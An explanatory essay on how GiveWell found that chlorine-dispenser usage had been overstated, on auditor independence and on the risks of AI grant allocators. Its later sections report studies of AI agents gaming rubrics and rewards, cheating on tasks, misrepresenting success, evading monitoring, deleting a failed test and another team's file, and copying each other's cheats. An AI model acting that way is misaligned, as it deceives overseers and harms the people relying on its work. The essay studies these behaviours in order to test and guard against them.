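Economists tested the idea in Kenya between 2003 and 2010. Dispensers with paid local promoters raised the share of households treating their water by 53 percentage points, and the effect lasted over 30 months, according to an essay that GiveWell researcher Mark Walsh later commented on. GiveWell's analysis of several trials suggested that chlorinating water cut deaths among young children by 14%. The research organisation that developed the programme later handed it to Evidence Action, a charity that expands low-cost health programmes, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Chlorine Dispensers for Safe Water in Kenya*.

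In January 2022 GiveWell recommended a grant of up to $64.7 million to maintain the dispensers in Kenya and add about 24,000 in Uganda and Malawi. It estimated that the grant would do about 7 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark. *Evidence Action's Dispensers for Safe Water program* says GiveWell expected "high-quality" monitoring data. GiveWell's staff had reviewed the monitoring protocol and suggested changes, and they had already cut the number of users in their model by 10% in case Evidence Action had counted too many.

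For two years the results were close to GiveWell's projections, but both came from the same monitoring system, so their agreement could not reveal an error they shared. Evidence Action installed the dispensers on budget, and its tests found chlorine in 56% of households' water in 2023, compared with the 55% that GiveWell had projected. GiveWell had also given a 70% chance that use in the new areas would be within 10% of use in the old ones, and the monitoring data showed that it was.

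The first warning came from researchers measuring child deaths in a follow-up to an earlier Kenyan trial. Some of their villages had Evidence Action's dispensers. In March 2024, they and Evidence Action reported that about a third as many people in those villages drank chlorinated water as the charity's data implied. The comparison was rough because the researchers' data were several years old, came partly from the pandemic and were collected with different methods.

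Evidence Action then arranged a better one. In late 2024 its staff carried out their usual monitoring in 69 Kenyan villages while independent interviewers tried to visit every household. The charity concluded that about 40% fewer people in Kenya used the dispensers than it had thought. (A GiveWell podcast in 2026 put the gap at 60%, but the written accounts from 2025 say 30–40%.)

Nobody had checked Uganda or Malawi, so in its September 2025 lookback GiveWell assumed a 25% shortfall there and lowered its estimate for the whole grant from 7 to 5 times the benchmark. It had already paid for a survey to replace that guess. GiveWell's *Development Innovation Lab and Innovations for Poverty Action — Chlorine Coverage Surveys* describes a plan to visit 160 villages and about 5,100 households for about $926,000. The researchers would list every household in each village, and independent staff would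 repeat Evidence Action's usual method in the same villages to help show whether the fault lay in the method or in how people had applied it.

The shortfall was much larger than GiveWell had assumed.

| | Kenya | Uganda and Malawi |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked | Evidence Action, with independent interviewers, 2024 | University of Chicago researchers and Innovations for Poverty Action, 2025 |
| Shortfall in users compared with routine monitoring | About 40% | About 70% |
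| What Evidence Action did | Began phasing out about 56% of its dispensers | Leaving Malawi and keeping 55% of the programme in Uganda |

GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25* reports an overall fall from roughly 5 million users to 2 million. It applies both figures to Uganda and Malawi, but the lookback gave 5.1 million as the routine count for all three countries, so the totals are less certain than the percentages.

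GiveWell declined to renew the grant in Uganda and Malawi because it estimated that renewal would do about 2 times as much good as its benchmark, well below its threshold of 8. Evidence Action applied its own limit of $690 per year of healthy life saved. Malawi was over the limit at $1,061, but the part of Uganda where the charity is keeping the programme was under it at $618. There, 1.8 million people will have a dispenser nearby and about 470,000 are expected to use it, which should prevent about 280 child deaths a year. Hundreds of thousands of people who use the other dispensers will lose them unless governments or communities take over.

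It is less clear why so few people used the dispensers. Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when it's hard* estimates that about 30% of sampled dispensers contained no chlorine, but some families ignored full ones. The early trials paid promoters, while the large programme relied on volunteers, which may explain part of the difference. Evidence Action is considering paying promoters.

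### How the error arose without fraud

Evidence Action's surveyors arrived unannounced at a randomly chosen water point. The promoter, whose job was to encourage people to use the dispenser, helped them list the households that drew water there. The surveyors were then supposed to pick four households at random and test their stored drinking water.

Each step left room for error. Promoters could most easily name the people they saw using the dispenser. If nobody was home at a chosen house, a surveyor with a daily quota could go next door instead of drawing another name, and the paper records would not show the switch. In the routine data, 66% of households said they used the dispenser, compared with around 30% in the independent survey. Erin Crossett, who leads GiveWell's water team, takes the gap as a sign that the charity's surveyors had been meeting unusually keen users.

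The test required judgement. A surveyor adds a chemical that turns chlorinated water pink, then matches the shade to a colour wheel. The palest shade on the wheel means 0.2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, and about 40% of the positive readings in the independent survey matched exactly that shade. Crossett found that her red shirt, reflected in the water, made it hard to judge the colour. The surveyors worked for the charity and probably hoped to see pink. When Evidence Action began to require photographs of each test in 2025, the share of positive results fell by 20 percentage points. If the share had been near the 56% recorded for 2023, requiring photographs alone removed about a third of the apparent users.

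Several modest errors like these can multiply into a large one. The numbers below are invented, and each correction removes 30% of the remaining users.

| | Households using the water points | Share with chlorine | Households with chlorinated water |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| After counting households correctly | 700 | 60% | 420 |
| After also sampling them fairly | 700 | 42% | 294 |
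| After also reading the tests strictly | 700 | 29% | 206 |

The true figure is $0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \approx 0.34$ of the reported one. An inspector who corrected only one of the three errors would still arrive at about twice the true figure. Surveying more households would not help, since each survey would repeat the same bias.

Evidence Action's supervisors telephoned 5–10% of the surveyed households, and its analysts looked at locations, times and unusual patterns in the answers. These checks could detect invented visits, but not mistakes made on real visits, such as going to the wrong house or reading clear water as faintly pink. Evidence Action now says that it had verified procedure without ensuring that the data were reliable.

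GiveWell's Julie Faller said in June 2026 that most of the gap probably came from people departing from the written protocol. GiveWell had largely considered the matter settled once it approved the monitoring plan, and other funders who do the same could miss similar departures. Faller's explanation is compatible with Evidence Action's, which puts more emphasis on the lack of independence because it let the departures go unnoticed and made them likely to favour the programme.

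### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Hiring outsiders is not enough if the organisation under review chooses and pays them. The Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to have private auditors measure their emissions each year and report to the regulator. Each factory picked its own auditor, and an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the contract.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. The regulator assigned auditors by lottery at about half of the plants, chosen at random. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, and engineers repeated some of their readings to check them. In the second year, the auditors earned more for accurate readings. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

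Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors had reported many of the offending plants as just under the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

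The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most. Honest readings presumably reduced pollution because factory owners expected the regulator to act on them. The researchers tested the changes together, so the experiment can't show how well central payment or repeat readings would work alone.

The result shows a weakness in how charities commission surveys. Even a respected outside firm has an incentive to please a charity that may hire it again. A funder can remove much of that incentive by choosing the firm and paying it directly, as GiveWell did in Uganda and Malawi, and by having a second team revisit some households.

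### What GiveWell changed

Between June and December 2025, GiveWell reviewed monitoring in six programme areas: its four top charities, water chlorination and malnutrition treatment. According to Walsh, teams of three or four researchers spent about three weeks on each. They asked who collected the data and who drew up the list of people to survey, how objective the measurements were, and whether anyone acted on the problems found.

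GiveWell also made 14 grants for independent monitoring and evaluation from August 2025. Four research organisations are surveying vaccination coverage in South Sudan, Nigeria, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Another survey in Nigeria covers malaria nets, preventive malaria medicine, vitamin A and vaccinations together, which spreads the cost of reaching each household. In Burkina Faso, GiveWell is paying for dried-blood tests to find out whether parents give children the second and third doses of malaria medicine at home, because until now it has relied on what parents say.

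Draft standards for future surveys cover the survey firm's independence, the number of interviews a surveyor may do, household selection, repeat visits, objective proof of important results and deadlines for sharing data. GiveWell is asking its grantees which requirements are feasible. Consulting them is sensible because rules that nobody can follow in a remote district invite the same quiet departures from protocol, but grantees also have an interest in lenient standards.

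GiveWell requires the 12 organisations in its latest round of chlorination grants to hire outside survey firms. Each grantee therefore chooses and pays its own firm, as in the old system in Gujarat. GiveWell has partly addressed this problem by paying the Aquaya Institute, a research organisation, to advise on methods and run regular quality checks while the firms collect data. If those checks include retesting the water in some homes, they could serve the same purpose as the engineers' checks in Gujarat.

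### Checking malaria nets against deaths

Even a perfect coverage survey shows only that people received or used something. GiveWell has also used the staggered rollout of malaria nets across the DRC's provinces to estimate whether the nets kept children alive. In a 2023–24 national health survey, mothers reported when each of their children was born and whether the child had survived. GiveWell's Steven Brownstone used these answers to compare survival among children born in the same province shortly before and shortly after a net campaign. Parents are unlikely to have timed births around the campaigns, since even the funder found their dates hard to predict.

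In April 2026 GiveWell reported that the campaigns reduced children's risk of death from any cause by 27%, which its staff said was close to their model's assumption. A later analysis, in GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”*, found a smaller effect. In rural areas well suited to malaria, children born in the year after a campaign had 16% lower mortality. The plausible range for the change in mortality ran from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.3, so that result alone could be due to chance. The evidence was stronger when the researchers combined all the groups born after a campaign ($p = 0.021$).

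GiveWell's model predicts a 28% fall in *malaria* deaths in the first year. Malaria may cause up to half of child deaths in those areas, so the model implies a fall of at most about 14% in deaths from all causes. The original estimate of 27%, which seemed to confirm the model's prediction, was nearly twice that. The later estimate of 16% fits it well.

The people who interviewed the mothers had no stake in the nets, which makes these data far more independent than a distributor's records. The analysis was less independent because Brownstone worked for the funder. He also had not planned all of it in advance. His early regressions showed that net use fell steadily after a campaign, and he then looked at deaths, using the method of an earlier published study, which limited his freedom to choose a flattering comparison. GiveWell hired an outside researcher to repeat the work and intends to submit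 it for peer review.

It also commissioned interviews in five provinces to look for failures. People described nets twisted into ropes for log rafts, and extra nets given to the family of a distributor's girlfriend. The interviews showed how nets were misused or diverted, but not how often this happened. Brownstone said his report would have been much more negative if he had only had the interviews.

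GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* draws on these findings to explain GiveWell's largest grant ever, for about 92 million nets. Funders can rarely check mortality this way. It was possible in the DRC because the country had a recent survey, campaigns at staggered dates and few other sources of nets, and because the expected effect was large enough to detect.

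### What to keep internal, and how much to spend

Charities still need to collect some data themselves. New Incentives, the Nigerian vaccination programme, tracks failed refrigerators, clinics that run out of vaccine, fraud and children enrolled twice. If a refrigerator fails, someone must replace the spoiled vaccine within days, so an outside survey that arrives six months later is too late. Evidence Action also monitored its own dispensers, because it wanted frequent data to guide its managers and a full census around more than 50,000 water points would have been far too expensive.

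The trouble began when figures collected to manage the programme also determined whether it deserved more money. Walsh suggests that charities keep most day-to-day monitoring internal and that outsiders check any figures GiveWell relies on for its decisions. This also helps the charity, because staff are more likely to report an empty dispenser if the report leads to a refill and does not count against the next grant.

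To decide how much to spend on outside checks, a funder can estimate the *value of information*, meaning how much better its decision is likely to be once it has the data. If $V(a,\theta)$ is the good done by decision $a$ when the true state of the programme is $\theta$, a perfectly accurate survey is worth

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\max_a V(a,\theta)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[V(a,\theta)\big].$$

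The first term is the expected result if the funder learns $\theta$ before choosing, and the second is the best it can expect by choosing now.

Suppose a funder is considering a $20 million renewal. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the programme does 12 times as much good as the benchmark, and a 30% chance that hardly anyone uses it and it does only 2 times as much. Other grants would do 8 times as much. Without a survey, the funder should renew, for an expected multiple of $0.7 \times 12 + 0.3 \times 2 = 9$. A survey would let it renew in the good case and move the money in the bad case, raising the expected multiple to $0.7 \times 12 + 0.3 \times 8 = 10.8$. The gain of 1.8 on $20 million is worth as much as an extra $4.5 million for the other grants, so a survey costing $926,000 is well worth buying. For a $2 million renewal, the same survey would be worth only $450,000, and the funder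 should look for a cheaper check. If the multiple in the bad case were 9 instead of 2, the funder would renew whatever the survey found, so the survey would be worth nothing for this decision.

The dispenser survey cost about 1.4% of the original grant. Elie Hassenfeld, who runs GiveWell, called it a mistake not to have seen the value of such a check sooner. He added that staff time was also a constraint, because commissioning a good survey takes nearly as much work as investigating another grant, and GiveWell had too few researchers to do this routinely.

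### AI as a checker

AI might relieve that shortage. In GiveWell's 2025 trial of AI critics, each review took about 75 minutes of staff time: 15 to gather documents and run the prompts, and an hour to read the criticisms. The human reviews of monitoring took three or four people three weeks per programme. According to GiveWell, only the lower end of the 15–30% range for useful criticisms comes from the trial, and the upper end is its staff's informal impression of newer models in December 2025. With 15 criticisms per review and 15% of them useful, each useful criticism takes only about half an hour of staff time.

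But somebody has to pick out the useful criticisms, and GiveWell reports that the AI was no help in filtering its own output. The AI also supported reasonable concerns with invented evidence. To argue that free chlorine might discourage officials from building piped water systems, it cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that never took place. For another criticism, it cited World Health Organization alerts that staff could not find. It also often claimed precise effects, such as a 15–25% loss of cost-effectiveness, without a sound basis.

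The most revealing review is the one of water chlorination, in which GiveWell's water team picked out four of about 15 criticisms as worth considering: muddy floodwater, lost investment in pipes, the size of the chlorine dose, and harmful by-products. None of the four concerned whether people were using the dispensers. However, GiveWell had already commissioned its survey and might have set aside a criticism that added nothing new, so this is not a fair test of whether an AI could have spotted the problem. But even a perfect critic that read only GiveWell's documents could only have doubted the 56% figure, because correcting it required someone to go and test the water.

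AI did better at suggesting what to measure. For preventive malaria medicine, it recommended blood tests instead of relying on parents' memories, much like the tests GiveWell is now funding in Burkina Faso. It also flagged that a wrong estimate of the number of children in an area would distort the coverage rate. A separate human team was identifying similar weaknesses at the time.

GiveWell tested models from 2025, and current ones are considerably stronger. In June 2026 GiveWell's Alex Cohen said models had become much better at spotting potential flaws, though he gave no new success rate. A colleague had predicted that by the end of 2026 a first pass by AI would be worthwhile for almost every programme. AI has also made independent data easier to use. Brownstone relied on the coding tool Claude Code to merge and analyse the health survey from the DRC, and said that a year earlier he could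 not have done all of it in the time available.

### What an allocator inherits from its data

An AI allocator that works from grantees' reports has the same weakness as GiveWell's spreadsheet. Write a report as

$$r = v + b + e,$$

where $v$ is the programme's true value, $b$ is the bias of the people who measured it and $e$ is random error. A funder may have chosen an excellent objective for $v$, with careful weights, but the system sees only $r$. When it searches for the highest $r$, it favours programmes with a large $b$ as well as those with a large $v$.

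Shrinking the estimates does not solve this. If the allocator keeps a share $B$ of each report's distance from the average, it also keeps $B \times b$ of the bias. Suppose a charity worth 9 pays for an independent survey and reports 9, while a charity worth 4 relies on friendly surveyors and reports 12. With an average of 5 and $B = 0.8$, the estimates shrink to 8.2 and 10.6, so the worse charity still ranks first. Over time, such an allocator would move money away from charities that measure themselves honestly.

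Training on more reports would not reveal the problem either. A model trained on Evidence Action's records could have predicted the next quarter's chlorine tests very accurately, much as hospital software accurately predicted medical costs. To find the problem, its developers would have to compare its predictions with someone else's measurements.

Funders could have an independent team measure a random sample of grants every year and use the gaps between reported and measured results to correct the other reports. Because any grant might be sampled, charities would also have a reason to improve their own data. The correction has to come from similar programmes, though. GiveWell extrapolated from a 40% shortfall in Kenya to assume 25% in Uganda and Malawi, where the same organisation used the same method, but the shortfall there turned out to be 70%.

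An allocator also needs to know who collected each number. GiveWell's model includes a discount for the risk of false monitoring results. In the discussion to which Walsh contributed, a commenter from IDinsight proposed publishing in advance the criteria for a smaller discount, such as separate surveyors, a neutral list of households and objective tests. A charity could then improve its rating by paying for a survey that met them, but the survey might lower its reported results. The discount for unchecked data would have to be large enough to make that risk worth taking.

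## Testing what an AI optimiser does with the remaining flaws

Even if a funder chooses its measures carefully, publishes its weights and pays outsiders to check the data, its objective will still contain undiscovered flaws. Human funders have worked with flawed objectives for decades, but they could consider only a limited number of options, and staff sometimes noticed when a rule gave a silly answer. An AI allocator may lack both protections. The evidence on how much this matters ranges from theorems to records of AI agents at work, and very little of it comes from grantmaking.

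### Values missing from the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only $J$ of them. The person's utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. The attributes compete for resources, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. The robot changes the world step by step until it has raised its own objective as far as it can.

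If this process settles, every unlisted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute, so the process would not have settled.

A health ministry might divide $100 million among four equally important goals. Spending $x$ million dollars on a goal produces $\sqrt{x}$ units of benefit, so each extra million helps less than the one before. The objective lists vaccinations and safe births but omits mental health and home visits to disabled people.

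| Spending on each listed goal | Spending on each omitted goal | Score | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million (start) | $45 million | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| $25 million | $25 million | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| $40 million | $10 million | 12.6 | 19.0 |
| $50 million | $0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective helps at first, because the ministry had been neglecting the listed goals. After the second row, the score keeps rising while the true benefit falls.

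In this budget, the damage stops when spending reaches zero. But the paper's main theorem shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large if two conditions hold. First, pushing any attribute far enough must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns and rising costs can ensure. Second, at least one unlisted attribute must be able to fall a long way, as patients' trust might if an allocator closed clinics to pay for vaccines.

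This result is theoretical and assumes that nobody stops the optimiser before it finishes. The proof doesn't require a computer, so a determined bureaucracy would do the same harm, but more slowly than AI. An official who moved $10 million a year would take four years to reach the best split and eight to reach one as bad as the original, so people would have time to object. Software that recalculates the whole budget could reach the split in the last row on its first day.

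Listing more goals helps. If the ministry added mental health to its objective and divided the money equally among three goals, the true benefit would be 17.3 instead of 14.1. But *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to an agent whose objective includes every attribute people care about, and finds conditions under which that objective can still lead to catastrophe.

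### More pressure on the same objective

Experiments on chatbots show a similar rise and fall. Developers often train a chatbot to score highly on a *reward model*, which has been trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures the effect of optimising more strongly for that score.

Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, then optimised a chatbot's answers against a proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the chatbot writes $n$ answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. In *reinforcement learning*, training adjusts the chatbot itself so that the proxy scores its answers higher. The researchers then checked the answers against the gold model.

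They measured pressure by how far the chosen answers had moved from the chatbot's original ones. The unit is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which for best-of-n equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as its square root, these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

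Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, choosing the best of 10 answers gains 0.76 and the best of 40 gains 0.83. The gain then falls to 0.66 for the best of 1,000 and 0.40 for the best of 10,000. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for searches of up to 60,000.

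Gao and colleagues point out that bell-shaped noise alone could not produce the fall, so the proxies must have had heavier-tailed errors or some other fault. Using a larger chatbot did not make the problem worse, since chatbots with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance with the same proxy. This suggests that the danger depends on how far a system searches relative to the quality of its measure, and that a more capable system is not necessarily more dangerous at the same distance.

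Those models are now several generations old, but later work has found much the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a chatbot without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and asked how much it helps to give the proxy more judgements to learn from. Their theory bounds the achievable gain by

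$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in the answers' true quality, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the request.

In the experiments, the best gain did grow roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$ as $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula matters less than the steeply diminishing returns. Multiplying the data by 500 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%, and going from 600 to 1,200 raises it by 5%. A foundation with 600 past funding decisions to train on would gain little by waiting for a few hundred more.

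The experiment closest to grant scoring replaces the reward model with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that an AI grader checks. Many funders give their human reviewers something similar. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions using either a weak or a strong grader. At each checkpoint, three leading models judged whether the answers really met the criteria that the grader had newly credited.

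| Training grader | Share of new credits that all three models rejected, medical | The same, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The grader wrongly gave credit in three ways, each about equally often. It accepted half of a two-part requirement, assumed something the answer had not stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. The first error could occur in grant review if a rubric required both a comparison group and a plan to follow it, and the grader gave full credit to a proposal that mentioned only a comparison group.

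The larger problem was in the rubric, and a better grader did not solve it. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong grader, judges using the rubric preferred its answers on 85.8% of questions. When the same kinds of judges compared overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

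About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% went to checking that claims were true or that faults were absent. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should include, but it is nearly impossible for them to list every way it could go wrong. Grant rubrics that ask for a theory of change, a risk register and a sustainability plan have the same imbalance. The judges in this experiment were also AI systems, so the size of the decline is less certain than its direction. One partial remedy is to keep changing the rubric during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random set of criteria at every training step, and found that removing 30–50% worked best.

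### Allocators that game their own score

In all these experiments, the system only produced text for someone else to score. An AI agent that can edit files or send messages has other ways to raise its score. *Reward hacking* means that an AI system games the objective it was given or trained on, and there is now good experimental evidence that the most advanced models do this.

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, one of which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The tracker covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent asked to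 free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

The rankings are approximate. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be between 1.2% and 7.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. Neither the statistical uncertainty nor this possible conflict of interest accounts for a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

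Telling a model not to cheat helps, but not reliably. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models security puzzles. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more when told not to. Some of the remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own computer systems. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested by Britain's AI Security Institute cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

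*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI to write software. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the set.

None of this measures cheating in grantmaking, where the risk depends heavily on what the allocator can do. A system that reads an application and returns a score has little opportunity to cheat in this sense, while one that maintains the cost-effectiveness model, writes to grantees and reports on its own results has plenty. If the second system's objective is a high average benchmark multiple, it could mark a guess as an independently measured figure, or drop a failed grant from the average. At the 2% rate found in real coding sessions, an agent that wrote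 up 1,000 grants would seriously misreport about 20. The rate in grantmaking may differ, because coding involves different tasks and different incentives to misreport, but 2% is high enough that a funder should measure the rate for its own system.

People who allocate money can also raise a metric without serving its purpose. Charity evaluators often report their *money moved*, the total that donors give on their advice. Suppose an evaluator directs $100 million to programmes 10 times as cost-effective as a benchmark. It could attract another $50 million by also recommending programmes 4 times as cost-effective as the benchmark, but the new donors would otherwise have supported programmes at 6 times. Money moved would rise by half, but the extra $50 million would do a third less good than it would have done otherwise. GiveWell publishes the amount it directs, but its funding bar limits this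 kind of growth.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small error of this type can have severe effects. In its main example, an agent receives a large reward $M$ each time it reaches its final goal, but then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the objective also gives a reward of $M/20$ for being in an intermediate state on the way to the goal, the agent gets more reward per step by staying there permanently. An evaluator's staff usually remember what donations are for, but an AI fundraiser that learned only from records of money moved would have no reason to prefer the better programmes.

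### Many funders with one model

If foundations make different mistakes, a good charity that one rejects can apply to another. This protection weakens when all the foundations use the same model.

Suppose ten funders each wrongly reject a good charity 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject it is $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million. Now suppose they all adopt one AI system that is wrong only 15% of the time. Each funder makes half as many mistakes, but about one good charity in seven gets no money from anyone. More generally, if each funder's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error across $n$ funders is

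$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

Adding funders shrinks the second term but never the first.

The case for concern therefore depends on how large $\rho$ is, and direct evidence about funders is lacking. The Swedish fellowship study found that language models' scores agreed more with one another than with the experts'. In the rubric experiment, the weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly identical. This is a reason to doubt that a second model gives an independent second opinion, although it does not prove that the two graders failed on the same answers.

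Human funders were never fully independent of one another, since thousands of donors relied on the same overhead ratio. But an AI system can make a shared mistake faster. In a single review, ChatGPT labelled more than a thousand humanities grants using one loosely worded question.

AI systems that can read each other's work may also copy each other's cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on six leading models and 20,111 agents, which shared a record of their submissions. With an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, compared with 94% after seeing a teammate's successful cheat. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

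These agents worked on tasks with automatic checks, and they saw each other's solutions directly. Grant agents at separate foundations would have less contact. But a single funder that runs many agents on one shared database should consider whether the other agents can still see a rejected shortcut.

### Staff who bend a bad rule

The caseworkers in Corpus Christi who chose the applicants hardest to employ partly ignored a bad objective, which made it less harmful. Software that ranks applicants by expected job placements would have followed the award scheme exactly.

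Staff discretion can also do damage, as it did when the chlorine surveyors departed from their protocol. The evidence is a set of individual cases, so it cannot show whether staff who bend rules do more good than harm. But it does show that a funder may not know how much its current results depend on such staff. An objective may have worked tolerably for years because people corrected for its flaws, and an AI system trained on the written rule would not learn those corrections.

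A language model might make similar corrections, since its training text includes a great deal about what people value. But its departures from the instructions would affect every application at once, whereas a caseworker's affect only her own clients. The model's departures may also depend on the prompt's wording, as in the allocation experiments led by Tencent.

### What an AI allocator could do better

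The opposing case is that AI systems can follow much better objectives than people can. A human reviewer with forty applications will struggle to apply more than a few criteria consistently, which is one reason funders settle for crude proxies. In the rubric experiments, each question had about 26 criteria. The strong grader agreed with the majority verdict of the three leading models on 92% of judgements, and those models agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with each other. A funder could therefore include outcomes that it now leaves out because reviewers cannot keep track of them, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model implies it should.

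An AI allocator can also read every annex, evaluation and audit report, where a person reads only the summary. Ordinary code will apply the same weights to every application, but a language model's judgement is less consistent, as ChatGPT's answers about heating systems showed. Repeating that review would at least have revealed the inconsistency easily, whereas few foundations ask their staff to score the same proposals twice.

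The strongest argument is that a funder can test an AI system before trusting it with money. The funder can run the system on a thousand hypothetical portfolios overnight, then change the objective and run them all again. Gavi had no comparable way to test how governments would respond to its $20 reward before offering it.

### A test with planted bad grants

Such a test needs invented proposals whose true value the designers know. The designers could invent 10,000 proposals, assign each one a true effect on people's lives, and then generate the reports, budgets and survey results that an allocator would normally see. They keep some measures out of the objective and look at them only afterwards. These *held-out measures* should include the true effect and several other values, such as service to remote districts.

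The designers then plant proposals that score well but do harm or achieve nothing. The human record supplies plenty of models:

- a job course that admits only people who would have found work anyway
- a charity whose own surveyors report three times the true number of users
- an estimate with a misplaced decimal point
- a proposal that mentions every item in the rubric and plans to do almost none of them
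- a vaccination drive that takes its nurses from clinics the objective does not count

The allocator should face as much choice in the test as it will in use. The next table shows why, using a rough calculation for 9,900 ordinary proposals and 100 planted ones. For ordinary proposals, true values and errors each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Planted proposals all have a true value of −2, but their scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 1.

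| Minimum score for funding | Proposals funded | Average score | Planted share | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,050 | 1.2 | 2% | 0.51 |
| 2 | 860 | 2.7 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 220 | 3.6 | 23% | 0.89 |
| 4 | 39 | 4.5 | 41% | 0.50 |

The objective would appear to work well in a test that funded the top 860, but if the real programme could afford only 39 grants, two-fifths of them would be bad. The average score improves in every row, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

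Experiments in AI training suggest that deliberately planting flaws is a useful test. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave an AI judge known weaknesses, such as a bonus for answers that praised themselves, and recorded the score with and without the bonus. The model being trained exploited the weakness in six of eight settings. On a health benchmark, training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4. The model tended to find a weakness sooner if the rewarded feature already correlated with answer quality. This suggests testing a grant allocator first with bad proposals that are well written or name famous institutions.

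If the allocator can take actions as well as give scores, the test should also include shortcuts that leave a trace. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable shortcuts into computing tasks so that software can count how often agents take them, without a person or another AI having to interpret what happened. A funder could let the allocator edit the field marked "independently measured" and log every change. Even if the allocator takes none of 300 such shortcuts, the true rate at which it takes them could still be about 1%, by the usual 95% standard, so a small trial is weak evidence that it avoids them.

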